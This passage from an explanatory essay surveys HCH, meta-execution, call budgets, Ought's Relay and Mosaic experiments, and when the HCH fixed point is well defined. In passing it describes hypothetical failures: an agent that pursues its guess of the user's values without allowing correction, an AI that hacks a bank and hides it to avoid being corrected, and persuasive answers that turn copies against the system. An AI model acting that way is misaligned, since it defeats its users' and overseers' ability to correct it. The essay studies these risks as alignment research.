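*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a second post from July 2020, describes how weak HCH can use a long tape without anyone writing it down. Someone might ask which state the machine is in after step 500 and which symbol is under the head. The copy who gets this question asks three questions about step 499: what the state and the symbol under the head were, which symbol was just to the left, and which was just to the right. He can work out step 500 from the answers. The copies he consulted ask about step 498, and so on back to the start. Every question stays short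 because it contains only the original problem and one or two numbers, and even a trillion has only 13 digits.

The copies repeat a huge amount of work this way, and their number can more than double with every step of the program. This doesn't matter in the ideal process, where answers come back immediately. So weak HCH is less limited than the list example suggests, at least when the original problem is short and the copies produce all the long data themselves. It still can't sort a million elements supplied from outside, because no copy can work out those elements from a short question.

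Zhu concludes that strong HCH avoids any limits that the structure of weak HCH places on thinking. That seems right about the structure, but H may not know which program to run. The proofs also assume that H never makes a mistake. If each copy gets his step right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, a program of 1,000 steps finishes without an error only about 37% of the time.

Using people in this way also creates a safety problem. A copy who moves a digit from one list to another doesn't know what the program is for, so his good intentions do little to make the result safe. Zhu lists this among the open problems of Christiano's programme, and asks whether the copies could handle every task we care about without in effect becoming transistors in some other AI.

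### Which version people mean by HCH

According to Zhu, by July 2018 Christiano meant strong HCH whenever he wrote "HCH", while most other people took it to mean weak HCH. But that November, Christiano posted his original definition on LessWrong under the name HCH, with only a short note at the top pointing readers to strong HCH. When a commenter asked what a tree of limited size could do, Christiano gave an optimistic guess, "at least if we strengthen the model by allowing pointers", which implies that plain HCH in that thread did not include pointers.

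*Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on how researchers reason about the idea, quotes the same definition and says that people now call it weak HCH. Its author then uses "HCH" for either version, reasoning that the choice affects the answers to questions about HCH but not which questions are worth asking. This is reasonable for that essay, but a reader who wants to know whether HCH can sort a long list needs to know which version is meant.

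The names caused another mistake in 2019, when a researcher explaining the various schemes on LessWrong wrote that weak HCH uses linear recursion, in which each copy consults only one other. To find 5 factorial, for instance, a copy asks for 4 factorial and multiplies the answer by 5. A reader asked how such a chain could decide whether someone should get laser eye surgery, which seems to require several separate questions, and pointed out that Vaniver's copies ask about three lemmas each. The researcher first replied that Vaniver must have meant strong HCH. After the reader cited the FAQ, where Zhu pictures weak HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes, the researcher reread Christiano's post on strong HCH and withdrew the claim.

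Weak HCH can branch, because the 2016 definition doesn't limit how many questions Hugh may ask. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, each copy asks three. Weak and strong HCH differ in what a message can contain and whether a copy persists after it answers.

### What H adds if a copy can keep working

One reader of Christiano's proposals thought the second of these differences might make H unnecessary. After enough rounds of amplification and distillation, the model that H consults may be more capable than he is. If each consultation is short and the model keeps no memory of it, H still has to divide the question and put the answers together. But if he can return to the same copy of the model, he could give it the whole question and keep telling it to make more progress.

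In that case nobody at the top is splitting the question any more. Developers had hoped the model would learn to split questions by imitating a system that did so. Without that, the scheme is no longer factored cognition. It amounts to one model overseeing the next, with more time to think. The reader allowed that this might work too, and that someone could tell H not to rely on a single copy. But then developers would have to decide how much reliance to allow, and the reader expected them to be trading safety for capability.

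The objection is weaker against HCH itself, where every copy is H and he can't hand the question to anyone more capable. If he returns to one copy for a thousand 15-minute sessions, he gets the result of 250 hours of his own thinking, which is the kind of answer Christiano wanted from HCH. In training, developers could limit the number of follow-ups, and a limit of zero would restore the version in which H consults each copy once. Where to set the limit depends on how far the developers trust a model that has worked on the same problem for a long time, and H may struggle to judge that if the model is already more capable than he is.

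## Meta-execution and meta-HCH

Pointers let H leave most of a problem unread, but he still reads the question he receives and decides by himself what to do about it. In meta-execution, Christiano hands that decision to copies of H as well. The first copy gets the question "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" instead of the original question. Here #1 is a pointer to what the agent remembers, and #2 is a pointer to what arrived from outside. The copies work out together what the agent should do, and a program then does it.

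If a user asks ordinary HCH "Is 38 even?", H reads the question and answers yes. In meta-execution, no copy knows at the start that the input mentions a number, or even that it is a question.

Christiano wanted to build a more powerful and robust agent, with the same values, out of copies of an existing agent. He calls the existing agent A, but the examples can use H instead. The proposal probably dates from 2017 or earlier, since commenters discuss it under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, a critique published by August 2017. Neither Christiano's description nor Ought's uses the word "meta-HCH". The term is a convenient label for an HCH tree that works out what H should do in some situation, instead of answering the original question directly.

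### From a message to an action

At first, a copy sees only the top of a tree of messages, which is one sentence containing two pointers. He has four operations: he can look at what a pointer stands for, create a new copy and get a pointer to it, send a copy a message and see the reply, or write his own reply, which ends his work.

Suppose #1 is the record of a long conversation and #2 is the user's latest message. The first copy creates @1 and asks, "Does #2 request anything?" The reply is "Yes, a recipe." He then creates @2, asks for a good answer to #2 given #1, and gets back the pointer #3. He replies, "Send #3, and remember (#1, then #2, then #3)." The brackets make one new message out of three old ones. Without reading the conversation, the request or the recipe, he has decided what the agent should do. Other copies read parts of them, and they could delegate some of that reading in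 the same way.

Another copy of H could understand a reply like this, but the first copy's reply goes to a program that has to print characters. In Christiano's solution, the program asks more questions, starting with what string the agent should output and then what state the agent should end up in. The new state is itself a message, so the program can store it as it is, but getting the string takes longer.

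If the string is "No", the program asks for the first character, and then for the string that remains without it. It asks for the character's ASCII code, the number computers use to represent it, which is 78 for a capital N. But the answer is also a message, and might be "two less than eighty". So the program asks whether the number is zero, and whether it is even or odd. Christiano stops there, but the program could get the rest by asking for half the number, rounded down, and repeating the same questions until it reaches zero. The answers would be even for 78, odd for 39, 19 and 9, even for 4 and 2, and odd for 1. With 1 for odd and 0 for even, these answers in reverse order are 1001110, which is 78 in binary.

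Reading one number this way takes 22 questions: eight about zero, seven about even or odd, and seven requests for half. Everything ultimately depends on questions with only two possible answers. If a copy replies with anything other than yes or no, the program can ask again, and it can list the accepted replies in the question.

### One short input, letter by letter

Ought explains meta-execution by starting with MH, its notation for any mechanism that makes calls to H, such as the HCH tree. At each call, H sees some context, such as a question and the sub-answers so far, and chooses an action, such as asking another sub-question. Nobody knows how his brain chooses the action, so Ought replaces H with something it can describe, called X. Whenever the first tree needs an action, X gives a second tree, made up of ordinary copies of H, the task "What action should we take in context #1?" The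 complete mechanism is therefore MMH.

The context is behind pointers all the way down to single letters. In a slightly shortened version of Ought's format, the input "Is 38 even?" becomes three words, #2, #3 and #4. The pointer #2 stands for the letters #5 and #6, #3 for the digits #7 and #8, and #4 for the letters #9 to #12. The second tree might then work like this:

| Copy | Question he gets | What he looks at | His reply |
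|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What action should we take in context #1? | #1, and sees three pointers | Reply "yes" |
| 2 | What word is #2? | #2, then the letters I and s | "is" |
| 3 | What word is #4? | #4, then the letters e, v, e and n | "even" |
| 4 | What is the last digit of #3? | #3, and sees two pointers | #8 |
| 5 | Is the digit #8 even? | #8, and sees 8 | "Yes" |

Copy 1 asks the other four questions. He learns that someone wants to know whether a number is even, but not which number. Copy 5 sees an 8 but doesn't know where it came from, and nobody looks at the 3. Copies 2 and 3 each read a whole word, but if that seemed too much, they could give each letter to a different copy.

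In ordinary HCH, H handles this input with one decision, the reply "yes". Here the copies look at something 11 times, send four messages and write five replies, which makes 20 decisions, not counting the creation of new copies. The earlier multiplication of 351 by 5019 took nine decisions, four of them by the first copy. If each of the nine needed a tree of this size, the multiplication would take 180 decisions, and probably more, because most of its questions are longer than "Is 38 even?" The program's questions about the final answer would add to that total. If developers then replaced H in the second tree with a third tree, the number of decisions would rise to 3,600. They could use distillation after each round to get a faster system, but they would first need enough examples from the slow one.

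Ought points out that a program can save some of this work by repeating H's recorded actions, as *Patchwork* does. If the next user asks "Is 58 even?", all five copies see what they saw before, because no one opened the pointer to the first digit, so the program can answer without H. Across all 90 two-digit numbers, copy 5 can see only ten different digits, and copy 1 only has to handle a yes or a no from copy 5. If H read each question in full, he would have to answer 90 different questions.

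### What the indirection adds

Christiano summarizes meta-execution as "annotated functional programming + strong HCH + a level of indirection". Annotated functional programming provides the nested, immutable messages, and strong HCH provides the copies that H can return to. The indirection comes from replacing the question somebody wants answered with one about what an agent should do.

His code expresses this as Meta(HCH(A, n)). HCH(A, n) is a tree of copies of A that may use up to n operations. Meta turns this tree into an agent by giving the tree the agent's state and input, asking it what to do, and carrying out the answer. This agent corresponds to Ought's X. A second round of amplification would build another HCH tree out of such agents, which would give the whole of MMH.

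Liam Donovan found meta-execution especially confusing and asked on LessWrong what HCH and functional programming would look like without the indirection. His best guess was that the tree would start with the specific question someone wants answered, instead of the generic question of what the agent should do next. In training, that question would be drawn from those the developers want the system to answer well. He also asked whether those two components mainly make the system more capable, while the indirection mainly provides security amplification, a reduction in the number of inputs that make a system misbehave.

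His guess fits the code, because HCH(A, n) without Meta is a tree that gets the question itself. The division of labour also seems mostly right. A question such as "What is [300] * [5019]?" already hides its numbers, and H could reuse his answer to "Is [38] even?" for other numbers, much as above. But someone had to choose where to put the brackets. Nobody has done that for a stranger's message, so the first copy reads it as written. The indirection puts the whole message behind a pointer before any copy sees it, so H can also reuse steps that don't depend on the message's wording.

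The stranger's message might be one that H shouldn't read. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the others. Having ten copies vote is no safer than relying on one if all ten read the same argument, because it will convince them all. Meta-execution might let the copies respond to a message without any of them considering anything as complex as the whole message. A copy who is asked only for the date of an event can't tell whether the original question was about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. He is harder to mislead because the piece he sees could have come from many different messages.

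This protection is weaker than it may sound. The rules allow copy 1 to ask for a full summary of the message, and a good summary of a persuasive argument may be persuasive too. The copies have to be careful about what they ask to see, and they may have to decide how careful to be without knowing what the message says.

### Fixed messages and a changing world

Many kinds of computer can run any program, but Christiano argued that meta-execution leaves very little choice among them if the combined system has to keep the values of the agent it is made from. His reason, as with immutable messages, was that developers would otherwise have to build conventions for changing data into every copy from the start. He saw no comparably simple approach in any other model of computation and invited readers to suggest one.

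The result is close to Lisp, a programming language in which programs can mostly compute new values instead of changing old ones. Ought similarly compares its system to Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. But the argument relies on nobody having found a good alternative, which is weaker than showing that none exists.

Ought thinks the copies can treat a search on Google or Wikipedia as a fixed function, provided the results change slowly compared with the time needed to solve the problem. Conversations are difficult because each message to a user changes the situation for every copy that might write the next one. If several copies could each write to the user, they would interfere with one another.

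Ought suggests the same indirection as one solution. The program gives the tree a pointer to a transcript of the conversation, along with the question of what message to send next. When the user replies, the program starts a new tree with a longer transcript, so nothing changes while a tree is at work. If the agent needs to remember more than the transcript, the question can include a state and the answer can include a new one, as in Christiano's opening question. If each tree made 1,000 calls to H, a conversation of 50 turns would take 50,000 calls, though copies who see the same context as before could reuse their earlier steps.

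The other solution is a new type of pointer, &1, which stands for the user and can't be duplicated. A copy of H who passes it on no longer has it. When a copy sends the user a message, he uses up &1 and gets the reply together with a new pointer, &2. Only one copy can talk to the user at a time, so the copies can't interfere with each other, and H only has to learn one extra rule. If this works, Christiano may have slightly overstated how little choice there is, although even this design avoids giving two copies something that either can change.

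### What H can't do in small pieces

A fluent translator often can't explain how she translates. She reads a sentence and a translation comes to her. If a tree splits the sentence among people who each see only a few words, none of them can use this skill, even if they are all fluent. Christiano credits the example to Wei Dai.

Christiano sketched how such a tree might work out what a sentence means. A copy gets a pointer to the list of words and divides the list in two at every possible place. For each division, he asks other copies what the two parts could mean, how plausible each meaning is, and then which combinations make sense. The person questioning Christiano tested this with a subtly ambiguous 20-word sentence about children who can't sit still in class. The first step alone has 19 places to divide it. Christiano reached one reading quickly, but wasn't sure the tree could find a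 subtler one without searching a very large database for similar phrases.

One objection in the discussion was that H would now need to know a lot of linguistics, which people don't need in order to translate. Machine learning systems had learned to translate from examples, but that didn't guarantee they could learn to apply linguistics in this way. Christiano agreed that having to learn a harder skill in order to learn an easier one is a general limit on iterated amplification.

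Christiano proposed breaking tasks into parts anyway and accepting that the system would lose some abilities. The translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the agent might lose its French entirely and only be able to suggest a dictionary. He called the person in this system an "impoverished overseer", able to respond to only the billion most common queries. The system might recover its French by learning from books and experts, storing what it learned in the agent's state. But this brings back some of the original risk, since a book or an expert can also mislead it.

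The pieces would have to be very small. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that none of 10⁸ simple queries would turn a careful person against the user, but quite unsafe assuming the same for a number like 10³⁰. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts these numbers into lengths of text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases and roughly 10³⁰ possible phrases of about seven words. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so the same numbers correspond to about 10 and 38 words of it.

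*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that with so few possible inputs, developers could record what H does with each one and use the table in his place. At 30 seconds per answer, recording 10⁸ answers would take one person about 400 years of full-time work, or a hundred people about four years. A table of 10³⁰ answers would be far too large to build, but the comparison still holds in principle. If no number of calls to the table could accomplish a task, then H can't accomplish it either when he sees this little at a time.

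Christiano saw a possible benefit in this, because if the table is enough, its questions form a small core of reasoning that researchers could study directly and from which a tree could build arbitrarily sophisticated thought. If amplification works well, he gave about a 50% chance that it would use a core that researchers explicitly understand, and a 50% chance that it would use a messy one learned from people. He left open whether the impoverished overseer could still produce arbitrarily sophisticated thought or the tree would get stuck.

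A critic of the proposal argued that the ability to help someone may be like the ability to speak French. To carry out a request well, a person has to guess what the user means and what she would object to, and he can't fully explain how he does either. People with a shallow grasp of a language often miss ambiguity, so a tree of such people would take its instructions too literally without realizing it. If it looked for outside information about people, it would face the same choice again, because large pieces might manipulate it and small ones would leave out what it needed.

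Christiano gives an example of how harmless steps can go wrong even if every copy means well. One copy asks what the user wants, gets a description of her values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. The tree has then produced an agent that pursues its own guess about what the user wants and has no reason to let her correct it. In a later discussion, Christiano suggested asking what the agent should do given its best guess about her values, since a good answer might be to check with her first. To choose the right question, a copy has to understand why the two differ. Christiano accepted that H would need more than good sense for this, and hoped that theoretical work would show which kinds of question are dangerous.

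A commenter under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* doubted that any particular method such as meta-execution would reach conclusions close enough to those of a group of people deliberating in ideal conditions. Christiano replied that an AI only needs to be competent and to help people stay in control of it while they deliberate however they prefer. This is a lower standard, but H may be unable to help people stay in control when he sees only a few words at a time.

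## Time and call budgets

Meta-execution limits how much of a message a copy sees. Whoever sets up an HCH tree also has to decide how long each copy may think and how many copies the tree may use in total.

Rafael Harth describes HCH as a family of schemes and writes each one as HCHₕ,ₜ, where h is the person and t is the time each copy has to think. A mathematician with a day per copy might split a conjecture into lemmas that the same mathematician wouldn't have time to state with ten minutes per copy.

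The time t covers only a copy's own thinking, so the clock has to stop while he waits for answers, as in the multiplication example. If the clock kept running and each copy spent half his time waiting, a first copy with 15 minutes would leave 7.5 minutes for the copies he consults, less than 4 for the copies they consult, and 28 seconds for a copy five levels below him. With the clock stopped, every copy gets the full 15 minutes however large the tree is.

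### Stopping the clock for real people

Nobody can freeze a person, so Ought considered three ways around the problem, each of which gives something up.

The simplest way to account for waiting time is to pause a worker's timer until his answer arrives. But he can keep thinking while the timer is paused. If an answer takes two days, a worker with a 15-minute limit has had two days to think about the question, so the limit no longer restricts his thinking much.

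Ought preferred to pause the timer at each sub-question and also have a new worker take over when the answer arrives. In the multiplication of 351 by 5019, the first copy asked three sub-questions, so four workers would play him. As with follow-up questions in strong HCH, each worker has only what the others wrote down. If the first worker didn't note that he was splitting 351 into 300, 50 and 1, the second worker sees the product of 300 and 5019 and has to guess why the first wanted it. Ought thought this was probably acceptable as long as workers could leave notes. It also suggested going further and giving each worker 15 minutes to make a single change to the workspace.

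The worker's remaining option is to write a simple program, before he leaves, that combines the answers. In the multiplication example, this could be "add the two answers and 5,019". That works well for arithmetic, but a mathematician who has asked for three lemmas usually can't write down in advance how he would turn them into a proof, especially if one turns out to be false.

### Splitting a call budget

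Even if each copy has only 15 minutes, the tree can grow forever, because every copy can ask more questions. Ought therefore gives each workspace a budget of calls to H. A copy who asks a sub-question sets the maximum number of calls from his budget that it may use. The reply includes the number of calls actually used, and the system deducts only those.

Suppose the person multiplying 351 by 5019 has a budget of 20 calls. He uses one himself, leaving 19, and allows each sub-question up to eight.

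| Sub-question | Most it may use | Calls it takes | Calls he has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 5019 | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| 50 × 5019 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 | 8 | 1 | 15 |

The first sub-question takes two calls because the copy who gets it asks another copy for 3 × 5019. With a budget of one call, he would have had to do the whole multiplication himself. The first copy also has to ask his questions one at a time. Three allowances of eight come to 24 calls, which is more than he has, so he needs to get the unused calls back from each question before asking the next.

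Christiano's budget for meta-execution works much the same way but counts operations. Looking at a message uses one operation, and so does sending one. The first copy starts with about 10⁹ operations, and a copy who sends a message must give the recipient part of his budget. The recipient can return whatever he doesn't need. A copy who runs out must reply immediately, but he can reply with an error message in which he asks for more operations and explains why he ran over. Since every message uses up some of the budget, no chain of questions can go on forever, which also helps keep the tree well defined.

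By this count, the earlier tree for "Is 38 even?" takes 15 operations, 11 for looking and four for sending. A budget of 10⁹ would be enough for about 67 million trees of that size. A person who needed ten seconds per operation would take around 317 years to use it up, so Christiano's figure only makes sense for software.

Budgets are difficult to divide well because a copy often can't know how hard a question is until somebody has tried to answer it. For workspaces that stay open after a reply, Ought suggested giving each sub-question a small share of the budget at first and adding to it later. An increase would mark the workspace as stale, so a worker would revisit it with a larger budget. Ought also wanted H to be able to ask what earlier parts of the tree had used their budgets on, as programmers use a profiler to find the slow parts of a program.

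### Three million years of work

In 2018 cousin_it asked Christiano how well HCH would do with limited resources. In cousin_it's example, each person can think for one day and ask ten questions of the next level, and there are ten levels in total. The first level has one copy, the second has ten, and the tenth has a billion:

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111

Each copy works for a day, so the tree does 1,111,111,111 person-days of work, or about three million years. Copies on the bottom level do nine tenths of this work, and they think alone because they have nobody to ask.

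If every copy can send all ten of his questions at once, the copies on each level work in parallel and the tree finishes in ten days. If each question depends on the previous answer, only one copy can work at a time, and the first copy's clock has to stop for nearly all of the three million years while he waits.

Assuming the copies could use pointers, Christiano guessed that a tree of this size was in the right range to "go from no calculus to general relativity". He said this depended on the person and was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. He was surprisingly optimistic, given that he had used the textbook on general relativity as his example of a hard problem.

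cousin_it replied that one day isn't even enough to get fluent with calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano didn't answer in that thread. Without such a description, it is hard to tell how much weight his guess should get.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* discusses the similar question of how the HCH of someone who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. Zhu thinks this would be difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, whose external memory would hold the knowledge so that no copy would have to learn it all. For instance, the memory might contain the rule for differentiating a power of x: multiply by the exponent, then lower the exponent by one. A copy given x³ could look up the rule and reply 3x² within a minute, without knowing what a derivative is.

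But another copy has to realize that the problem calls for a derivative. And the memory starts empty, so the copies have to invent calculus before they can look it up. Three million years is presumably more time than all the mathematicians and physicists between Newton and Einstein spent on the subject. But they could study for years before contributing anything, whereas a copy has to catch up and contribute on the same day.

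### Ten minutes and ninety seconds

From September to November 2018, Ought tested short time limits on real people in an experiment called Relay, which Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. Players worked on math problems from the website Project Euler, which usually require some programming. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left the problem to someone who hadn't seen it before. Ought didn't require players to split the problem into parts, so Relay was close to Ought's iteration scheme, in which each copy leaves notes for the next.

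The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Many problems may not have received enough time. Goldhaber and Evans expected a single player to need between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) gives a slightly earlier count of 281 attempts, which is about seven attempts, or 70 minutes, per problem. Some of the players couldn't have solved the problems alone either. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work, and noted that they hadn't compared the two rigorously.

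Each player had ten minutes. One later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. This player made the most progress when the notes named a step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On the problem with the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total, but a one-line bug remained at the end because the problem was too large for anyone to find it in ten minutes.

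This supports cousin_it's worry, at least for notes that people have to read from the top. An external memory can hold any amount of calculus, but a copy can use it only if he finds the right page before his time runs out. Some players seem to have realized this, since they spent part of their turn tidying the notes for the next player.

Ought also tested trees of questions, using a web app called *Mosaic*. In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. Participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, in all but one session. They worked under time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace, in all but the last. *Mosaic* could also treat time as a budget, so a participant who asked a sub-question could pass on some of his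 own time.

One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes. Ought found that a group working this way needs at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few questions in its one-hour sessions. They also hadn't agreed on whether to use all the time they received or return what they couldn't use well. Ought was confident that with more practice and more time per question, the participants could learn to answer these questions reliably. It was hesitant to conclude anything about factored cognition in general, which so far seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

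Ought reported no comparison in which people worked on the same problems with different time limits. Relay and *Mosaic* differed in their tasks and in how they divided the work, as well as in minutes per worker, so the results can't show how much a longer t would help. Ninety seconds made people frantic, which might make a problem harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much each workspace can read and write, for example to 400 characters, instead of limiting people's time.

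### How much H reads

A time limit also restricts how much H can read, but only loosely. At 250 words a minute, he can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes. Ought's 400 characters are about 70 words. Christiano's estimates for meta-execution put the safe limit between 10 and 38 words.

William Saunders, who wrote *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, named the two kinds of limit. He calls the person in H's position the overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can look at as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may only look at inputs from a fixed, finite set, and must pass on everything else unread. This definition doesn't limit his time, so he could spend a whole day on ten words.

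Saunders thought it was easy to confuse the high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth versions. A reader might picture the high-bandwidth overseer, find the scheme plausible, and then become more confident because Christiano believed it could work. But Saunders understood Christiano to consider the low-bandwidth version most likely to work, so the reader would be combining evidence about two different proposals.

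The high-bandwidth overseer brings ordinary common sense to each question, so his solutions are easier for other people to understand and less likely to contain surprises. Saunders thought developers could already build some version of the scheme. They might also be able to leave hard philosophical questions to the overseer when they came up, whereas a low-bandwidth scheme would need explicit methods for these from the start.

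A misleading argument or a blackmail threat might turn the person against the system, a weakness that meta-execution was meant to address. The risk grows with the size of the tree. If one copy in a million went wrong by chance, cousin_it's tree would contain about 1,100 faulty copies before any of them spread the problem to others.

Low bandwidth is meant to prevent this, but H then no longer reasons the way people normally do. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge what a picture contains. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears. To defend this, he says that two lines meeting at 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. The argument can continue down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could therefore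 classify images by building up from the pixels. But no copy in such a tree would recognize a cat at a glance. Saunders says people would first have to work out explicit methods of reasoning, which the AI would then learn.

Wei Dai, who compared helping someone to speaking French, doubted that people could do this for helpfulness. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he asked what advantage the system would have over ordinary machine learning if it had to learn helpfulness from outside sources instead.

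He gave the example of an AI that he asks to make money. It hacks into his bank undetected because it doesn't know that he would consider this wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, which a competent system would probably avoid. He was more worried about an AI that hid the hacking because it knew its user would otherwise correct it. He thought small steps could more plausibly rule this out, since the AI would have to do something actively wrong. He added in passing that a tree that takes this care at every step probably has to be bigger to perform equally well. Taking this care would then use some of the call budget.

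Saunders described the trade-off to Wei Dai in similar terms. If the copies see more, the system may be generally competent but could work against its user. If they see very little, it may never deliberately work against its user, but it could be too incompetent to keep the user in control. He wasn't sure whether any setting in between would be good enough on both counts.

In 2019 Ought ran experiments with an intermediate limit of this kind. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who has to decide, for example, what a music critic thinks of an album, but can read at most 650 characters, or a little over 100 words. Two experts who have read the whole review propose different answers. One is honest and the other tries to mislead the judge, although neither can lie about quotations from the review. The judge may ask up to six questions. The experts give competing answers to each,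 and another judge with the same limits decides between them. This continues until a judge can choose without asking anything.

Ought had moved to this design partly because splitting up any interesting task had required extremely large trees, and it hoped that checking an answer would be easier than producing one. But the new trees also grew large. If every judge asks all six questions, four levels need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges. One real tree ran for over two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and didn't reach a decision at the top. Ought said it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably, and it changed the rules so that trees would finish. Under the new rules, the two experts agree on a single path to explore and drop their disputes about the rest. Four levels then need only four judges, but nobody checks the other branches.

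## Depth limits and whether the unbounded tree is well defined

Limits on time and calls make the tree smaller than HCH as defined, but a tree with no limits may not have one definite answer. In November 2018, cousin_it pointed out to Christiano that HCH is a fixed point, meaning a policy for answering questions that gives the same answers H would give while consulting it. cousin_it wrote that there are probably many such policies and that some might be weird. A system that only approximates HCH could end up at the wrong one.

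Christiano agreed, replying that specifying H leaves a whole class of solutions unless the questions are well-founded, meaning that every chain of sub-questions ends. If one of those solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and Christiano "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

So the equation A(Q) = Hᴬ(Q) picks out a single process for some people and not for others, depending on which questions they ask.

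### Adding one level at a time

To see when the equation has exactly one solution, it helps to build the tree from the bottom. Let A₀ be H with no machine. A₁ is H consulting A₀, A₂ is H consulting A₁, and in general

Aₙ₊₁(Q) = the answer H gives to Q when he can consult Aₙ.

Aₙ is then a tree of depth n, with n levels of copies below the first H.

Suppose, for example, that H knows that 1! is 1 but can do only one multiplication per question. To find 4!, he asks for 3! and multiplies the answer by 4. If he can't get an answer to his sub-question, he replies that he doesn't know.

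| Question | A₀ | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1! | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2! | don't know | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3! | don't know | don't know | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4! | don't know | don't know | don't know | 24 | 24 |

Each answer stops changing once the depth reaches the height of the question, which is the number of sub-questions in the longest chain that starts from it. The question 4! leads to 3!, then 2!, then 1!, so its height is 3. Its answer is the same at depths 0, 1 and 2 but changes at depth 3, so a few equal answers in a row don't show that a question has settled. No single depth settles every question. For example, A₁₀₀ can find 101! but not 102!. HCH is the policy that gives every question its settled answer.

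The same is true of any H whose chains all end. H answers a question of height 0 without asking anything, so every Aₙ gives the same answer. The sub-questions he might ask for a question of height 1 all have height 0, so from depth 1 onwards he hears the same answers however deep the tree is. He therefore asks the same second question after the first answer, and so on until he writes the same reply. By the same argument, if all questions of height k or less have settled by depth k, every question of height k + 1 has settled by depth k + 1.

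This also shows that the solution is unique. Any policy that satisfies the equation must give H's unaided answers at height 0. Those answers determine its answers at height 1, and so on for every greater height.

The height must account for every sub-question H might ask, whatever answers he gets, because his second question can depend on the answer to his first. If his time and the length of messages are limited, he can ask only finitely many different questions. König's lemma then implies that if every chain of sub-questions ends, there is a longest one.

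All this assumes that H behaves the same whether or not he knows the machine is there. Suppose he multiplies 3 by 5019 carefully when he is alone, but does it in his head when he has a machine, because he expects another copy to catch any mistake. A₀ and A₁ could then give different answers even though H asked nothing in either case. Developers could avoid this by giving the bottom copies a machine too, one that always replies "no answer". A copy who never uses it can't tell that he is at the bottom. For well-founded questions, this machine's replies don't matter. If it replied to everything with nonsense, the copy who gets 1! would still answer 1, because he doesn't ask, and every correct number in the table would stay the same.

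### When the chains don't end

Vaniver's example of a strategy that fails was an H who passes on his question unchanged. The equation then reduces to A(Q) = A(Q), which every policy satisfies, including one that gives perfect answers and one that always says "banana". In a bounded tree, the bottom copy has no one to consult, and each level passes his answer up unchanged, so adding levels doesn't improve it.

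A chain can also go on forever while each copy does useful work. Suppose H wants to know whether any whole number above 1,000 has some rare property that he can check for in a given number. He checks 1,001, finds that it doesn't have the property, and asks a copy whether any number above 1,001 does. That copy checks 1,002, and so on. If such a number exists, some copy eventually finds it and everyone above him correctly says yes. If none exists, the chain never ends. Each copy then repeats the answer of the copy below him, so the equation is satisfied whether they all say yes or all say no.

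Other strategies leave the equation with no ordinary solution. Suppose H gets a yes-or-no question, asks the machine the same question and reverses its answer, perhaps because he is convinced it is always wrong. Whichever answer the machine gives, H gives the other, so the machine can't be answering as he would. In a bounded tree, each added level reverses the answer, so the result depends on whether the depth is odd or even.

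A solution exists if the machine may answer at random. Let p be the probability that it says yes. H then says yes with probability 1 − p, which equals p only when p is one half. But adding levels doesn't lead to this solution. If the bottom copy says yes with probability 0.9, the copy above him says yes with probability 0.1, the next with 0.9, and so on forever.

cousin_it was thinking of a stranger case, a "universal answer" that, like the corrupting answer in Christiano's work on considered judgment, brainwashes its reader into repeating it. A machine can give this answer every time only if H consults it on every question. If he answers even one question without asking, the machine has to give his answer too, and the earlier argument then protects every question of finite height. In a well-founded tree, the text can reach a copy only if another copy wrote it without having read it first.

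That could still happen, for example if someone asks the tree for the most persuasive argument and a copy finds one. The universal answer would then be part of the only solution. If the questions are well-founded, HCH is guaranteed to have one set of answers, but those answers can be bad.

cousin_it's other example was an HCH that is irrationally convinced that God exists, with a proof that can't be communicated. Each copy believes it because the machine says so, and passes on both the conclusion and the claim that the proof won't fit in a message. An HCH with the opposite conviction could support itself in the same way. This seems a more realistic worry than brainwashing. It doesn't need an extraordinary piece of text, only copies who trust one another about something that none of them has checked.

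Checking answers for safety can also produce an endless chain. To guard against corrupting answers, Christiano proposed that H ask the machine about each one before reading it. If H does this for every answer, he must also check the answer to that question, and the one after that. He could make an exception for a plain yes or no, which is too short to contain an argument. But the copy who does the checking must then examine the suspicious answer in some other way, such as in small pieces, or he will begin by asking the same question he was asked.

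### Making every chain end

Kennaway suggested that H should ask only smaller questions, which works if sizes can't keep shrinking forever. If sizes are whole numbers, a chain that starts from a question of size 20 can contain at most 20 more questions.

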